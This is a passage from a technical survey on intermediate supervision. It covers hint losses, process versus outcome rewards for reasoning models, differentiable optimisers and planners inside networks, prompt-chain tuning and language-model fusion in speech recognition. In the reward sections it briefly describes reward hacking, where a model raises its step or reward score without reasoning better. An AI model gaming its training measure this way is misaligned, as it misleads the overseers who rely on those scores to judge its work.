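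In the version with hints, the researchers trained the first part to name the shape in each square or mark the square as empty. They then trained the second part on the first part's outputs. In the version without hints, they trained both parts together on the yes-or-no answer.

| Training images | Test error without hints | Test error with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 40,000 | 36.0% | 3.1% |
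| 80,000 | 12.4% | 0.01% |

Guessing would give an error of about 50%, and most of the standard methods tested did no better. The network without hints made no errors on its training images at any of these sizes, so its difficulty here was generalising to new images. After much tuning, a larger version reduced the error on 80,000 images to 6.7%.

The version with hints in the table is a pipeline, because its two parts learned separately. Gülçehre and Bengio also tried a hybrid, training on the hints for one pass through the 40,000 images and then on the final answer alone. The test error reached zero by the 18th pass, so the hints were needed only to give joint training a good starting point. In another version, they trained on both losses at once and gradually reduced the weight on the hints from 1 to 0.1. That version also learned faster than one trained on the answer alone.

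Later training methods made the hints unnecessary. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the same task with a general-purpose network that had 98.5% fewer parameters. They used newer techniques such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The network made no errors when trained on 486,000 images, and its error was about 1% when trained on 80,000. Hints therefore still reduced the amount of data needed, but the original failure was partly due to the training methods available in 2013.

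Ramapuram and Webb then set a harder task, in which a network must decide whether every symbol in an image can be paired with another of the same type. With eight symbols drawn from four types, ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 79% accuracy. A network designed to add up evidence for each type across the image reached 100%, again without intermediate labels, so knowledge about the steps can be built into the architecture instead of supplied through labels.

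### What depth and segmentation add to acting

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, tested intermediate steps on more realistic tasks. Their agents drove through a city and rode a dirt bike along trails in one video game, and fought opponents in a maze in another. Some agents received only the image, while others also received maps of the scene that showed, for example, each point's distance (depth) and the kind of object it belonged to (segmentation).

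With perfect maps from the game software, the success rate roughly doubled in driving and trail riding, and the number of opponents defeated rose by more than 20%. Depth and segmentation maps helped most, while maps of motion and surface colour helped less. These gains show how much it would help to solve the vision problem completely, which no real car can do. The researchers therefore also trained a vision network to predict the maps from the image and used its predictions during the test. These imperfect maps still improved performance on all three tasks.

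The predicted maps came from a larger network, so the gain could have come from its size or structure. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a network with the same structure on the driver's actions alone, with no labels for the maps. This agent needed about ten times as much data to match the one with predicted maps. Both agents succeeded on nearly all the training routes, so the labels mainly helped in new places.

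The comparison favours labels in one respect, because a game can produce depth maps for every frame at almost no cost. If a labelled frame of real driving costs more than ten times as much as an unlabelled one, needing a tenth as many frames does not save money.

### Rewarding reasoning steps or final answers

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so trainers can read and judge each step. In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores each step. Like auxiliary losses, process rewards provide a training signal for the intermediate steps.

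*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. A model trained by rewarding correct final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But when the final answer was correct, the first model's solution contained a wrong step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second model. One such solution gave the right number of face masks but included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Raters often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

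Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions, and used it to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward from the reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from the reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

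The combination in the last row did best on both measures, but the third row came close without any human solutions beyond five examples in the prompt. Its reward model was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet its scores matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels just 77%. The researchers suspect that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

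The best-known result in favour of step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. When they used this model to choose solutions, 78.2% of the answers were correct on 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment on identical solutions. All these tests measured how well a reward model works for choosing solutions. The researchers chose not to use the reward model to train the model that writes the solutions.

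*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes problems with using reward models to train reasoning. The company instead trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and a required layout. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the work. They also wanted to avoid the extra computation needed to retrain a reward model, and suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

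According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of DeepSeek's report described a failed attempt to use process rewards. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. This is useful experience from a large project, but not a controlled comparison of rewards for intermediate steps with rewards for the final output.

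DeepSeek later rewarded one property of the reasoning itself. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the researchers rewarded its successor, DeepSeek-R1, for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The weight on an auxiliary loss controls the same trade-off.

### Where step rewards still help

A controlled comparison from 2026 favours step rewards for a small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on school arithmetic. The process reward was the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, and the total reward was

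$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

| Weight on steps, $\lambda$ | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (final answer only) | 53.8% |

On a test of 1,319 questions, the ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to be due to the choice of questions. But the paper gives only one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the figures would change with another training run. The dip at 0.1 could come from a real conflict between the rewards, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, or it could be partly chance.

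The training method, which DeepSeek also used, helps explain why step rewards matter more for weak models. It samples several attempts at a problem and compares their rewards $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts with a positive $A_i$. If every attempt is wrong, the outcome rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all five attempts about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). With 16 attempts, that falls to about 19%. Palandye and colleagues used five attempts, and DeepSeek used 16 with a far stronger model. Process rewards can still rank the failed attempts. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, they have their full effect even when their weight $\lambda$ is only 0.1.

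Steps-only training gave higher accuracy but less sound reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for answer-only training and 60% for the mixture with $\lambda = 0.9$. Its solutions were also the longest and sometimes repeated themselves. The soundness figures are at odds with the paper's abstract, which credits steps-only training with more valid steps. The mixture's accuracy was less than three points below that of steps-only training, and its solutions were sound much more often, though 45 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

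### What labelled steps cost

Labeling each step takes a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels and discarded about a quarter of them, while Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer takes one to four tokens (pieces of text) to write and a full solution takes hundreds. One way to reduce this work is to train a step checker using only final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, but reports that earlier checkers trained this way often failed to locate the wrong step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses a program to check each step against the type of result it should produce. This needs no step labels, but it doesn't catch a wrong number of the right type.

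People may also choose the wrong steps to label or reveal. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes training in which a model receives parts of a solution as hints. In one example with three hints, revealing the first half of the solution gave a success rate of 6.2% because it left out the difficult fourth step. Choosing hints that included that step raised the rate to 43.8%.

Outside mathematics, even deciding what makes a step correct can be hard. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that when a model looks up documents, each step needs both sound logic and support from the retrieved text. For an agent that acts over many steps, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that trainers often have to judge an action by the eventual outcome, which makes the process reward partly an outcome reward.

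Finally, a model trained on step scores can learn to raise them without reasoning better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a scorer rewards plausible steps, a model may learn to "sound correct while becoming less reliable". *VeriGate* (2026) also cautions against using learned step scores as the main reward. The rule for combining scores can add to the problem. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. An argument written as ten steps with a probability of 0.97 each gets 0.74, while the same argument written as five such steps gets 0.86. This does little harm when choosing among finished solutions, but a model trained on this score could learn to pack more into each step, which would make its mistakes harder to find.

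### When the combination wins

Combining step labels with a final loss is most likely to beat both pure designs when training on the final answer alone works poorly, the task depends on the labelled step, and the labels are reliable and easy to obtain. The shape task met all three conditions. With 40,000 images, the hybrid made no test errors, compared with error rates of 3.1% for separate training and 36.0% for training on the answer alone. Keeping the final loss also lets training correct a badly chosen step, especially if the weight on the step labels falls over time.

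Rewarding intermediate steps has less of an advantage once a system often succeeds without help and a program can check its answers, as with DeepSeek's model on mathematics. Step rewards may still be worth using there if people need to follow the reasoning. When nobody can reliably check the final result, Uesato and colleagues recommend feedback on the steps, because training on a flawed measure of success can reward a system for manipulating that measure.

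## Engineered algorithms inside a jointly trained system

Engineers can use labels to specify what the intermediate steps of a jointly trained system should produce. They can also fix how a step works by keeping a known algorithm, such as a filter, a route planner or an optimiser, as one stage and training the learned stages around it. Gradients then have to pass through the algorithm, and an algorithm written to allow this is called a differentiable layer. Building trainable systems from such parts is called differentiable programming. The graph transformer networks of the cheque reader were an early example.

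Engineers build known algorithms into a jointly trained system so that it doesn't have to learn them from data. A network that learns to plan routes from examples has to learn both what an obstacle looks like and how to find a way around it. With a planner built in, it only has to learn what an obstacle looks like.

### Getting a gradient through an optimiser

Many engineered stages look for the value $z$ with the lowest cost $f(z,t)$, where $t$ comes from a learned stage:

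$$z^*(t) = \arg\min_z f(z,t)$$

Joint training needs the derivative $dz^*/dt$, and there are two common ways to get it. Unrolling treats each step of the algorithm as a layer of a network and applies the chain rule back through all of them. Implicit differentiation uses only the solution. At the minimum, the slope $f_z$ is zero, and it stays zero at the new minimum when $t$ changes. Differentiating $f_z(z^*(t),t)=0$ with respect to $t$ gives

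$$f_{zz}\frac{dz^*}{dt} + f_{zt} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dz^*}{dt} = -(f_{zz})^{-1}f_{zt}$$

An optimiser that minimises $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$ over $z$ pulls $z$ towards both $t$ and zero. At $t=4$ the solution is $z^*=2$. Here $f_{zz}=2$ and $f_{zt}=-1$, so $dz^*/dt = -f_{zt}/f_{zz} = 0.5$. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z^*-3)^2$, the gradient of the loss is $-1$ with respect to $z^*$ and $-0.5$ with respect to $t$. A training step of size 1 raises $t$ to 4.5, and the same optimiser then returns $z^*=2.25$.

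Unrolling reaches the same derivative gradually. If the optimiser runs gradient descent from $z=0$ with a step size of 0.25, its first three values are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and their derivatives are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. Training has to store every step, which takes time and memory when there are thousands. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses implicit differentiation for a robot controller, and gets the derivative by solving one system of linear equations.

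An unrolled derivative can also become less accurate at first, even while the solution improves. Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022) analysed this for quadratic costs in *The Curse of Unrolling*. Consider $f = \tfrac{1}{2}tz^2 - z$ at $t=1$, where the solution is 1 and its true derivative with respect to $t$ is $-1$. Two steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 take $z$ from 11 to 3.5, removing three-quarters of the error, but the unrolled derivative goes from 0 to $-5.75$. A smaller step size can avoid this early phase, but the derivative then converges more slowly.

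*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that leaving the early steps out of the derivative calculation reduces the problem and saves memory. In the example, the full calculation gives $-1.92$ after six steps, and leaving out the first four gives $-1.06$.

Implicit differentiation avoids the early phase but assumes that the solver has reached the minimum. It also has to account for limits on the solution. If $z$ may not exceed 1.5 in the first example, the solution stays at 1.5 when $t$ changes slightly, so its derivative is 0 with respect to $t$ and 1 with respect to the limit.

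### An optimiser as a layer

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) applied this method to quadratic programs, which minimise a quadratic objective subject to linear equalities and inequalities. It differentiated the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at a constrained minimum. The solver does most of the algebra needed for the gradients while finding the solution, so computing them takes almost no extra computation. It solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds. A leading commercial solver, which could not process them as a batch, took 4.7 seconds.

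An experiment by Amos and Kolter shows what a known algorithm contributes to removing noise from signals made of flat stretches with occasional jumps. Total variation denoising, a standard method, finds a signal that is close to the noisy one but changes little from point to point. Because this is an optimisation problem, they could use it as a layer and train the matrix used to measure the changes.

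| Method | Mean squared error on test signals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 29.8 |
| Optimisation layer, random starting matrix | 53.3 |
| Total variation denoising, tuned by hand | 16.5 |
| Optimisation layer, started from total variation | 14.4 |

Training improved the known method by about an eighth. When the same layer started from random values, it did worse than the ordinary network, although it learned a matrix similar in pattern to the standard one. The benefit therefore came from the engineers' knowledge of the problem, with joint training as a refinement. The cheque reader's designers had used joint training in much the same way.

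In another experiment, Amos and Kolter trained the layer on 9,000 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. It learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a convolutional network, which overfitted. But if training gets a constraint wrong, the layer will enforce it just as strictly as a correct one.

The computation in an exact optimisation layer grows with the cube of the number of variables, compared with the square for an ordinary layer, so doubling the size multiplies the work by eight instead of four. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at around 1,000 variables. *A Gauss-Newton-Induced Structure-Exploiting Algorithm for Differentiable Optimal Control* (2025) still describes the amount of computation as an obstacle to using such layers in deep learning. Solvers have since become faster. One by Bravo-Palacios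 and colleagues ran up to 15 times as fast as a leading differentiable solver on ordinary processors and up to 58 times as fast as one on graphics processors. They used it to race a full-size car, though they tuned the controller on the car by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs no gradients.

### A planner inside a network

Value iteration is a classic planning algorithm. On a map divided into squares, it repeatedly updates the value of every square:

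$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking move $a$ from square $s$, $P$ gives the probability of landing on each square $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each round spreads information about the goal one square further. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed that a round amounts to sliding a small filter over the map and taking a maximum, both standard operations in image networks. They built a fixed number of rounds into a network and trained the whole network on examples of correct moves. The network had to learn which parts of the image to reward or avoid, and what each move does.

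On new maps with random obstacles, they compared it with two image networks that had no planner. A route counted as a success if it reached the goal without hitting anything.

| Map size | With value iteration | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the planner completed far more routes than the fully convolutional network, even though its error on single moves was higher (0.11 against 0.09). A route fails after one bad move, but the planner's errors were mostly in places where they did no harm.

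Keeping the algorithm's structure also reduced the need for training data. Value iteration applies the same rule in every round, and Tamar and colleagues compared this with letting the network learn a separate rule for each round. On 16 × 16 maps, with a fifth of the training data, the success rate was 98.2% with the shared rule and 91.9% with separate rules. With all the data, the rates were 99.3% and 95.6%.

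A planner adds little when a task doesn't require planning. In one task, a network had to follow links through an encyclopedia to a target page. Starting from the root page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries with a planner and 1,025 without one. Starting from random pages, where it might have to go back toward the root before following another branch, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries with a planner and 304 without one.

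Labels for the intermediate step still improved performance. In a test of crossing Martian terrain shown in photographs, the network trained only on correct routes succeeded 84.8% of the time. A pipeline with an obstacle classifier, trained separately on labels from elevation data, succeeded 90.3% of the time.

### Training a forecaster through a planner and controller

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to driving. A neural network forecasts where another vehicle will go. A hand-written planner then generates candidate paths, discards any the car could not follow, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum of penalties for collision risk, distance from the goal, departure from the lane and harsh control. A controller refines the chosen path within the car's limits. Gradients reach the forecaster through both algorithms. To make this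 possible, *DiffStack* relaxes the planner's choice so that it is differentiable, and differentiates the controller's solution implicitly.

The researchers used recordings from 1,000 street scenes in Boston and Singapore. They calculated each path's cost using the other vehicle's real movements and scored it relative to a planner that ignored that vehicle, with lower scores being better.

| How the forecaster learned | Average forecast error | Driving cost (hundredths) |
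|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy only | 1.32 m | −1.61 |
| Accuracy, weighted by relevance to driving cost | 1.43 m | −1.77 |
| Driving objectives only | 1.37 m | −1.87 |
| Accuracy and driving objectives | 1.27 m | −1.86 |
| Perfect forecasts, for comparison | 0 m | −2.25 |

Joint training increased the benefit of the forecasts by about 15% without making them less accurate on average. Weighting the separate loss by relevance achieved more than half of that gain, so a better measure for the stage again provides part of the benefit of joint training. Training on driving objectives alone (third row) left the average error almost unchanged but ruined the forecaster's probabilities, which would mislead an engineer who read them as a measure of confidence. This happened because the planner's cost function ignored how spread out each forecast was.

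Karkus and colleagues also tested a faulty interface by shifting all the forecaster's training targets by one metre. The separately trained system then drove worse than one that ignored the other vehicle, with a cost of +3.13. Joint training lowered the cost to −1.61, matching the separately trained system without the fault. Compensating in this way is useful when parts fit together badly, but it could also hide a fault that an engineer would prefer to find and fix.

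In simulated driving over ten seconds, the jointly trained system again had a lower total cost. Its collision term was almost identical to the separately trained system's (−8.20 against −8.21), and most of the improvement came from staying in the lane, because poor forecasts had been making the car swerve unnecessarily. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, and the system forecast only the nearest one, so the test is weak evidence of performance in busy traffic. Keeping the planner and controller ensured that paths stayed within the car's modelled limits, whatever the network forecast. It did not guarantee that the car would avoid collisions, because collision avoidance was only a term in the cost.

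Later systems extend joint training further upstream and downstream in the pipeline. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner that passes gradients to the forecasts, the cost weights and the initial plan. *MIND-Stack* (2025) describes a system that covers the whole path from sensor input to drive output and ran on a real vehicle platform.

### Choices without a useful gradient

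A planner that picks one path from a list has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, like the recogniser that had to choose between *mère* and *mer*. Gradient methods can then get stuck in poor solutions, as Qi and colleagues note, so engineers train with a smooth substitute called a relaxation. DiffStack's planner gives candidate $n$, with cost $C_n$, the probability

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\beta C_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\beta C_m}}$$

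The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the probabilities are concentrated on the lowest-cost candidate. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle one metre to the left at a cost of 1.0 or one metre to the right at a cost of 1.2. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and a system that averaged the two paths would steer 10 centimetres left of centre, into the obstacle. With $\beta=20$, the average is 96 centimetres to the left. With $\beta=100$, it is almost exactly one metre, but the gradient is almost zero. DiffStack avoids the averaging problem by using the probabilities only in training, where it compares them with a target path, and picking a single path when it drives.

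Other relaxations change the optimisation problem itself. Cameron and colleagues describe work that adds a quadratic term to linear programs, and work that relaxes whole-number decisions to fractions and then adds constraints to push the answer back towards whole numbers. For the driver choosing between routes of 20 and 22 minutes, adding $2(a^2+b^2)$ to the average time, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares given to each route, assigns 75% to the first route and 25% to the second. This split changes smoothly with the travel times, but a single driver can't carry it out.

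A straight-through estimator keeps the exact output and changes only the gradient. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one in DIVA, a driving system that trains its controller through a model of the car's engine, brakes and steering. The throttle has no effect when the command is to brake, so its true gradient there is zero. DIVA computes the real throttle value but uses a slope of 0.1 in the backward pass, so that the controller can still learn around starts and stops. The resulting gradient differs slightly from the car model's true gradient.

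DIVA scored 86.7 on a simulated driving benchmark, compared with 83.3 for a widely used system with a hand-tuned controller. DIVA's jointly trained planner scored only 83.8 with the old controller, so almost all the gain came from the new one. Sending more of the controller's gradient to the planner could also reduce performance. On 52 difficult routes, DIVA scored 69.3 when the planner received a tenth of the gradient, 65.5 when it received none and 60.7 when it received all of it. Only the difference between 69.3 and 60.7 was too large to attribute to chance. At full strength, the control loss had distorted the planned route.

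### When the built-in algorithm is wrong

An engineered stage limits the whole system if its assumptions are false, and more training may not help. The original value iteration networks used the same filters on every square of every map, as if a step east had the same result on open ground and next to a wall. They could partly compensate by giving obstacles a very low reward, but *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that agents using them often got stuck in place.

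The limit was clearer in mazes. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained several planning networks on 25,000 mazes of each size. In 35 × 35 mazes where the shortest route took 100 to 200 steps, the original design, which used fixed filters, never reached the goal. A version that computed each move's effect from the local map succeeded 99.99% of the time. It also used more rounds of planning and extra losses on intermediate rounds, but restoring the fixed filters while keeping those changes sharply lowered success.

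A wrong model can also do damage that the main score doesn't reflect. Replacing DIVA's car model with a much simpler one hardly changed the score on the difficult routes (68.6 against 69.3), but it made the ride about 50% jerkier. Even the detailed model overestimated the car's speed at first. The trained controller used the throttle in ways that the original measurements had barely covered, so the engineers had to correct the model using data from the controller's driving.

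### Tuning chains of language-model calls

Many newer pipelines consist of several calls to a language model. One call might turn a question into a search query, and another might write an answer from the documents found. The components exchange text, and the search engine between the calls is ordinary software, so no gradient can pass from the answer back to the first prompt. Engineers can still tune the prompts together by trying changes and keeping those that improve the final score.

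DSPy, a programming framework released in 2023, automates this. A programmer specifies the inputs and outputs of each call and a way to score the final answer. One of DSPy's methods runs the pipeline on training questions, keeps the runs that scored well, and inserts their intermediate texts into the prompts as worked examples. A search query from a successful run becomes an example for the first call, although nobody labelled it. The same records can also be used to adjust the model's weights.

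TextGrad, released in 2024, works backwards through a chain of texts, as backpropagation does through a network. A language model criticises the final answer, then comments on how each earlier text should change. Another call uses these comments to rewrite the prompts. The comments can give more detail than a score, such as that a query left out a date. They are gradients only by analogy, because they do not measure a rate of change, and even a small edit that follows them may not improve the result. GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, also has a language model review records of past runs, but it tests the rewritten prompts and keeps several that do best on different examples.

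Without true gradients, the search can take a lot of computation and give noisy results. If each call has ten candidate prompts, two calls give 100 combinations and five give 100,000, so an optimiser can test only a small fraction of them. The test scores are also imprecise. A pipeline that answers 70% of 100 test questions correctly has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The best of many similar prompts may therefore score highest by chance, and engineers need to check it on new questions.

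The text between calls stays readable, but a call, like any jointly trained module, can drift from its intended job. For example, the first call could learn to put a guessed answer into the search query, and the second could learn to copy it. The score might rise while the documents contributed less and less.

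## Speech recognition and the separate language model

During the 2010s, speech engineers began replacing a chain of recognition stages with single networks. Many of these networks are still used with one of the old stages, the language model, which estimates the probability of a sequence of words without using the audio. Engineers keep it mainly because there is far more written text than transcribed speech to train on.

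### The classical recogniser

For a recording $x$, a classical recogniser looks for the words $y$ with the highest probability. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The first factor measures how well the words explain the sound, and the second how likely the words were in the first place. Four parts do the work:

- The acoustic model scores short slices of sound against phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. It traditionally uses a hidden Markov model, which lets each phoneme last for a shorter or longer time.
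- The pronunciation dictionary lists the phonemes in each word. *Night* and *knight* have the same ones.
- The language model supplies $p(y)$.
- The search combines these scores and looks for the best sentence without trying every possible one.

A hybrid recogniser keeps this structure but uses a neural network in the acoustic model. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, describe building one for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with 960 hours of training speech. Their word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words, show what each step added on the harder of the two test sets:

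| System | Word error |
|---|---|
| Older statistical acoustic model, each phoneme on its own | 56.1% |
| Phonemes in context, with adaptation to each speaker | 22.9% |
| Neural acoustic model | 10.0% |
| Further training on whole utterances | 8.8% |
| Neural language model added | 5.5% |
| Second neural language model re-scores the candidates | 5.0% |

The last two steps changed only the language model and removed more than two-fifths of the remaining errors. The early acoustic models also mattered for training, because the neural network learned from the phoneme timings they produced.

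### End-to-end recognisers

An end-to-end recogniser learns directly from recordings and transcripts. Transcripts do not give the time of each word, so the network also has to match the text to the sound. There are three common designs:

- Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, then merges repeats and removes blanks, so that "s, blank, e, e, blank, e" becomes "see".
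- A transducer also moves through the sound slice by slice, but bases each choice on the text it has already written as well as on the sound.
- An attention model writes the transcript one piece at a time and learns which parts of the recording to use for each piece.

During training, CTC and transducers add up the probabilities of all the alignments that give the correct transcript, much as the cheque reader added up all the routes that spelled the correct amount. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that CTC predicts each label independently of the others, given the network's encoding of the sound. Nothing in CTC therefore explicitly checks whether the words make sense together.

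### When end-to-end systems caught up

In 2019, Lüscher and colleagues found that their hybrid system still made fewer errors than their attention model. When both used neural language models, the hybrid system had error rates of 2.3% on the clean LibriSpeech test and 5.0% on the harder one, compared with 2.8% and 9.3% for the attention model. They reported relative reductions in error of more than 15% and 40%.

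The gap was much wider with only 100 hours of training speech. The hybrid had error rates of 5.8% and 18.6%, and the attention model had 14.7% and 40.8%. The comparison was uneven because the hybrid had a simple language model and the attention model had none. But the amount of speech clearly mattered too. With all the training speech, the best attention model without a language model had an error rate of 4.4% on the clean test, the same as a hybrid with the simple language model.

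These systems were trained without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recordings to the training data. Lüscher and colleagues cite an attention model from the same year that used augmentation and reached word error rates of 2.5% and 5.8%. Much of the hybrid's lead therefore depended on how the end-to-end systems were trained.

Products have to meet other requirements too, such as showing words as the user speaks. In *Two-Pass End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Sainath, Pang and colleagues (2019) reported that Google's transducer could do this but was less accurate than its large conventional system. An attention model was about as accurate as the conventional system but could not process speech as it arrived. They therefore combined the transducer with the attention model, which reduced the transducer's errors by 17% to 22%.

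An improved version of this combination overtook the conventional system the next year. Sainath, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model ...*, reported a word error rate of 6.1% on voice searches, against 6.6% for the conventional system. The new system was also slightly quicker to detect that the user had finished speaking. It took up 0.18 gigabytes, while the conventional system needed about 87, including 80 for its larger language model.

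This result depended on several changes. A transducer trained only on voice searches had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with 6.3% for the conventional system under the same conditions. The engineers added telephone calls, YouTube videos and other speech to the training data, labelled by source. They also changed the training schedule, which brought the error rate down to 6.2%. Training on accented English from eight countries made up for the lack of a pronunciation dictionary. On Indian English, for example, the error rate fell from 24.7% to 17.8%, compared with 23.9% for the conventional system, which still did slightly better on South African English.

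The winning system also had two stages. The transducer passed a lattice of scored candidates to an attention model, which re-scored them. The engineers trained this second stage while keeping the transducer fixed. Once the system also had to decide when the user had finished speaking, the transducer alone had an error rate of 6.8%, slightly higher than the conventional system's. The result is good evidence for neural networks that need no pronunciation dictionary, but weaker evidence for training everything together.

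*High-Accuracy and Low-Latency Speech Recognition with Two-Head Contextual Layer Trajectory LSTM Model* (March 2020) still described hybrid systems as dominant in industry, partly because they responded quickly. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) added that engineers had optimised them for products over decades. By 2023, Prabhavalkar and colleagues were describing end-to-end models as becoming the prominent approach.

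### Adding a language model back

An end-to-end recogniser learns word patterns only from transcripts, while a separate language model can learn from any text. The LibriSpeech corpus has about 10 million words of transcripts but comes with 800 million words of text from books. Google's conventional system had a language model trained on about a trillion words.

Language model fusion combines the two sources. The simplest version, shallow fusion, adds a weighted language model score while the recogniser searches for the best sentence:

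$$\log p(y \mid x) + a \log p_{\text{ext}}(y)$$

Here $p_{\text{ext}}$ is the external language model, and engineers choose the weight $a$ by testing values on held-out recordings. Shallow fusion reduced the error rate of Lüscher and colleagues' attention model from 4.4% to 2.8% on the clean test and from 13.5% to 9.3% on the harder one.

Researchers have also trained recognisers jointly with a language model so that the network learns how to combine the two. According to *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (McDermott, Sak and Variani, 2020), these methods did not displace shallow fusion, partly because shallow fusion requires no retraining. An engineer can swap in a new language model for medical dictation or voice search and leave the recogniser unchanged.

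Shallow fusion has a flaw, however. The recogniser has already learned from its transcripts which words are likely, so its output includes an internal language model:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p_{\text{int}}(y)$$

Adding an external model on top counts prior expectations about the words twice, and the internal ones may be wrong for the new use. Subtracting them leaves the evidence from the sound, to which the external model can add its own expectations:

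$$\log p(y \mid x) + a \log p_{\text{ext}}(y) - b \log p_{\text{int}}(y)$$

If every model were exact, Bayes' rule would set both weights to 1. The derivation also assumes that words sound the same in the old and new settings, so it does not correct for a noisier room or an unfamiliar accent.

Engineers commonly approximate the internal language model in one of two ways, because it is not a separate part of the recogniser that they can read out. The density ratio method of McDermott and colleagues trains a second language model on the transcripts used to train the recogniser and subtracts its score. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, instead set the sound's contribution inside the recogniser to zero and use the recogniser's predictions from the preceding text, which requires no extra training.

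Suppose a recogniser trained on text messages has to transcribe tales of chivalry, and a word could be either *night* or *knight*. In text messages *night* is much more common, so the recogniser gives it a probability of 0.9 and *knight* 0.1. The words sound identical, so these figures come entirely from the internal model. A language model trained on tales of chivalry gives 0.3 and 0.7. A separate language model trained on the text messages makes fuller use of context than the recogniser does and gives 0.96 and 0.04. With both weights set to 1 and a perfect estimate of the internal model, the scores are:

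| Method | Score for *night* | Score for *knight* | Probability of *knight* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | −0.11 | −2.30 | 10% |
| Shallow fusion | −1.31 | −2.66 | 21% |
| Density ratio | −1.27 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Internal model estimation | −1.20 | −0.36 | 70% |

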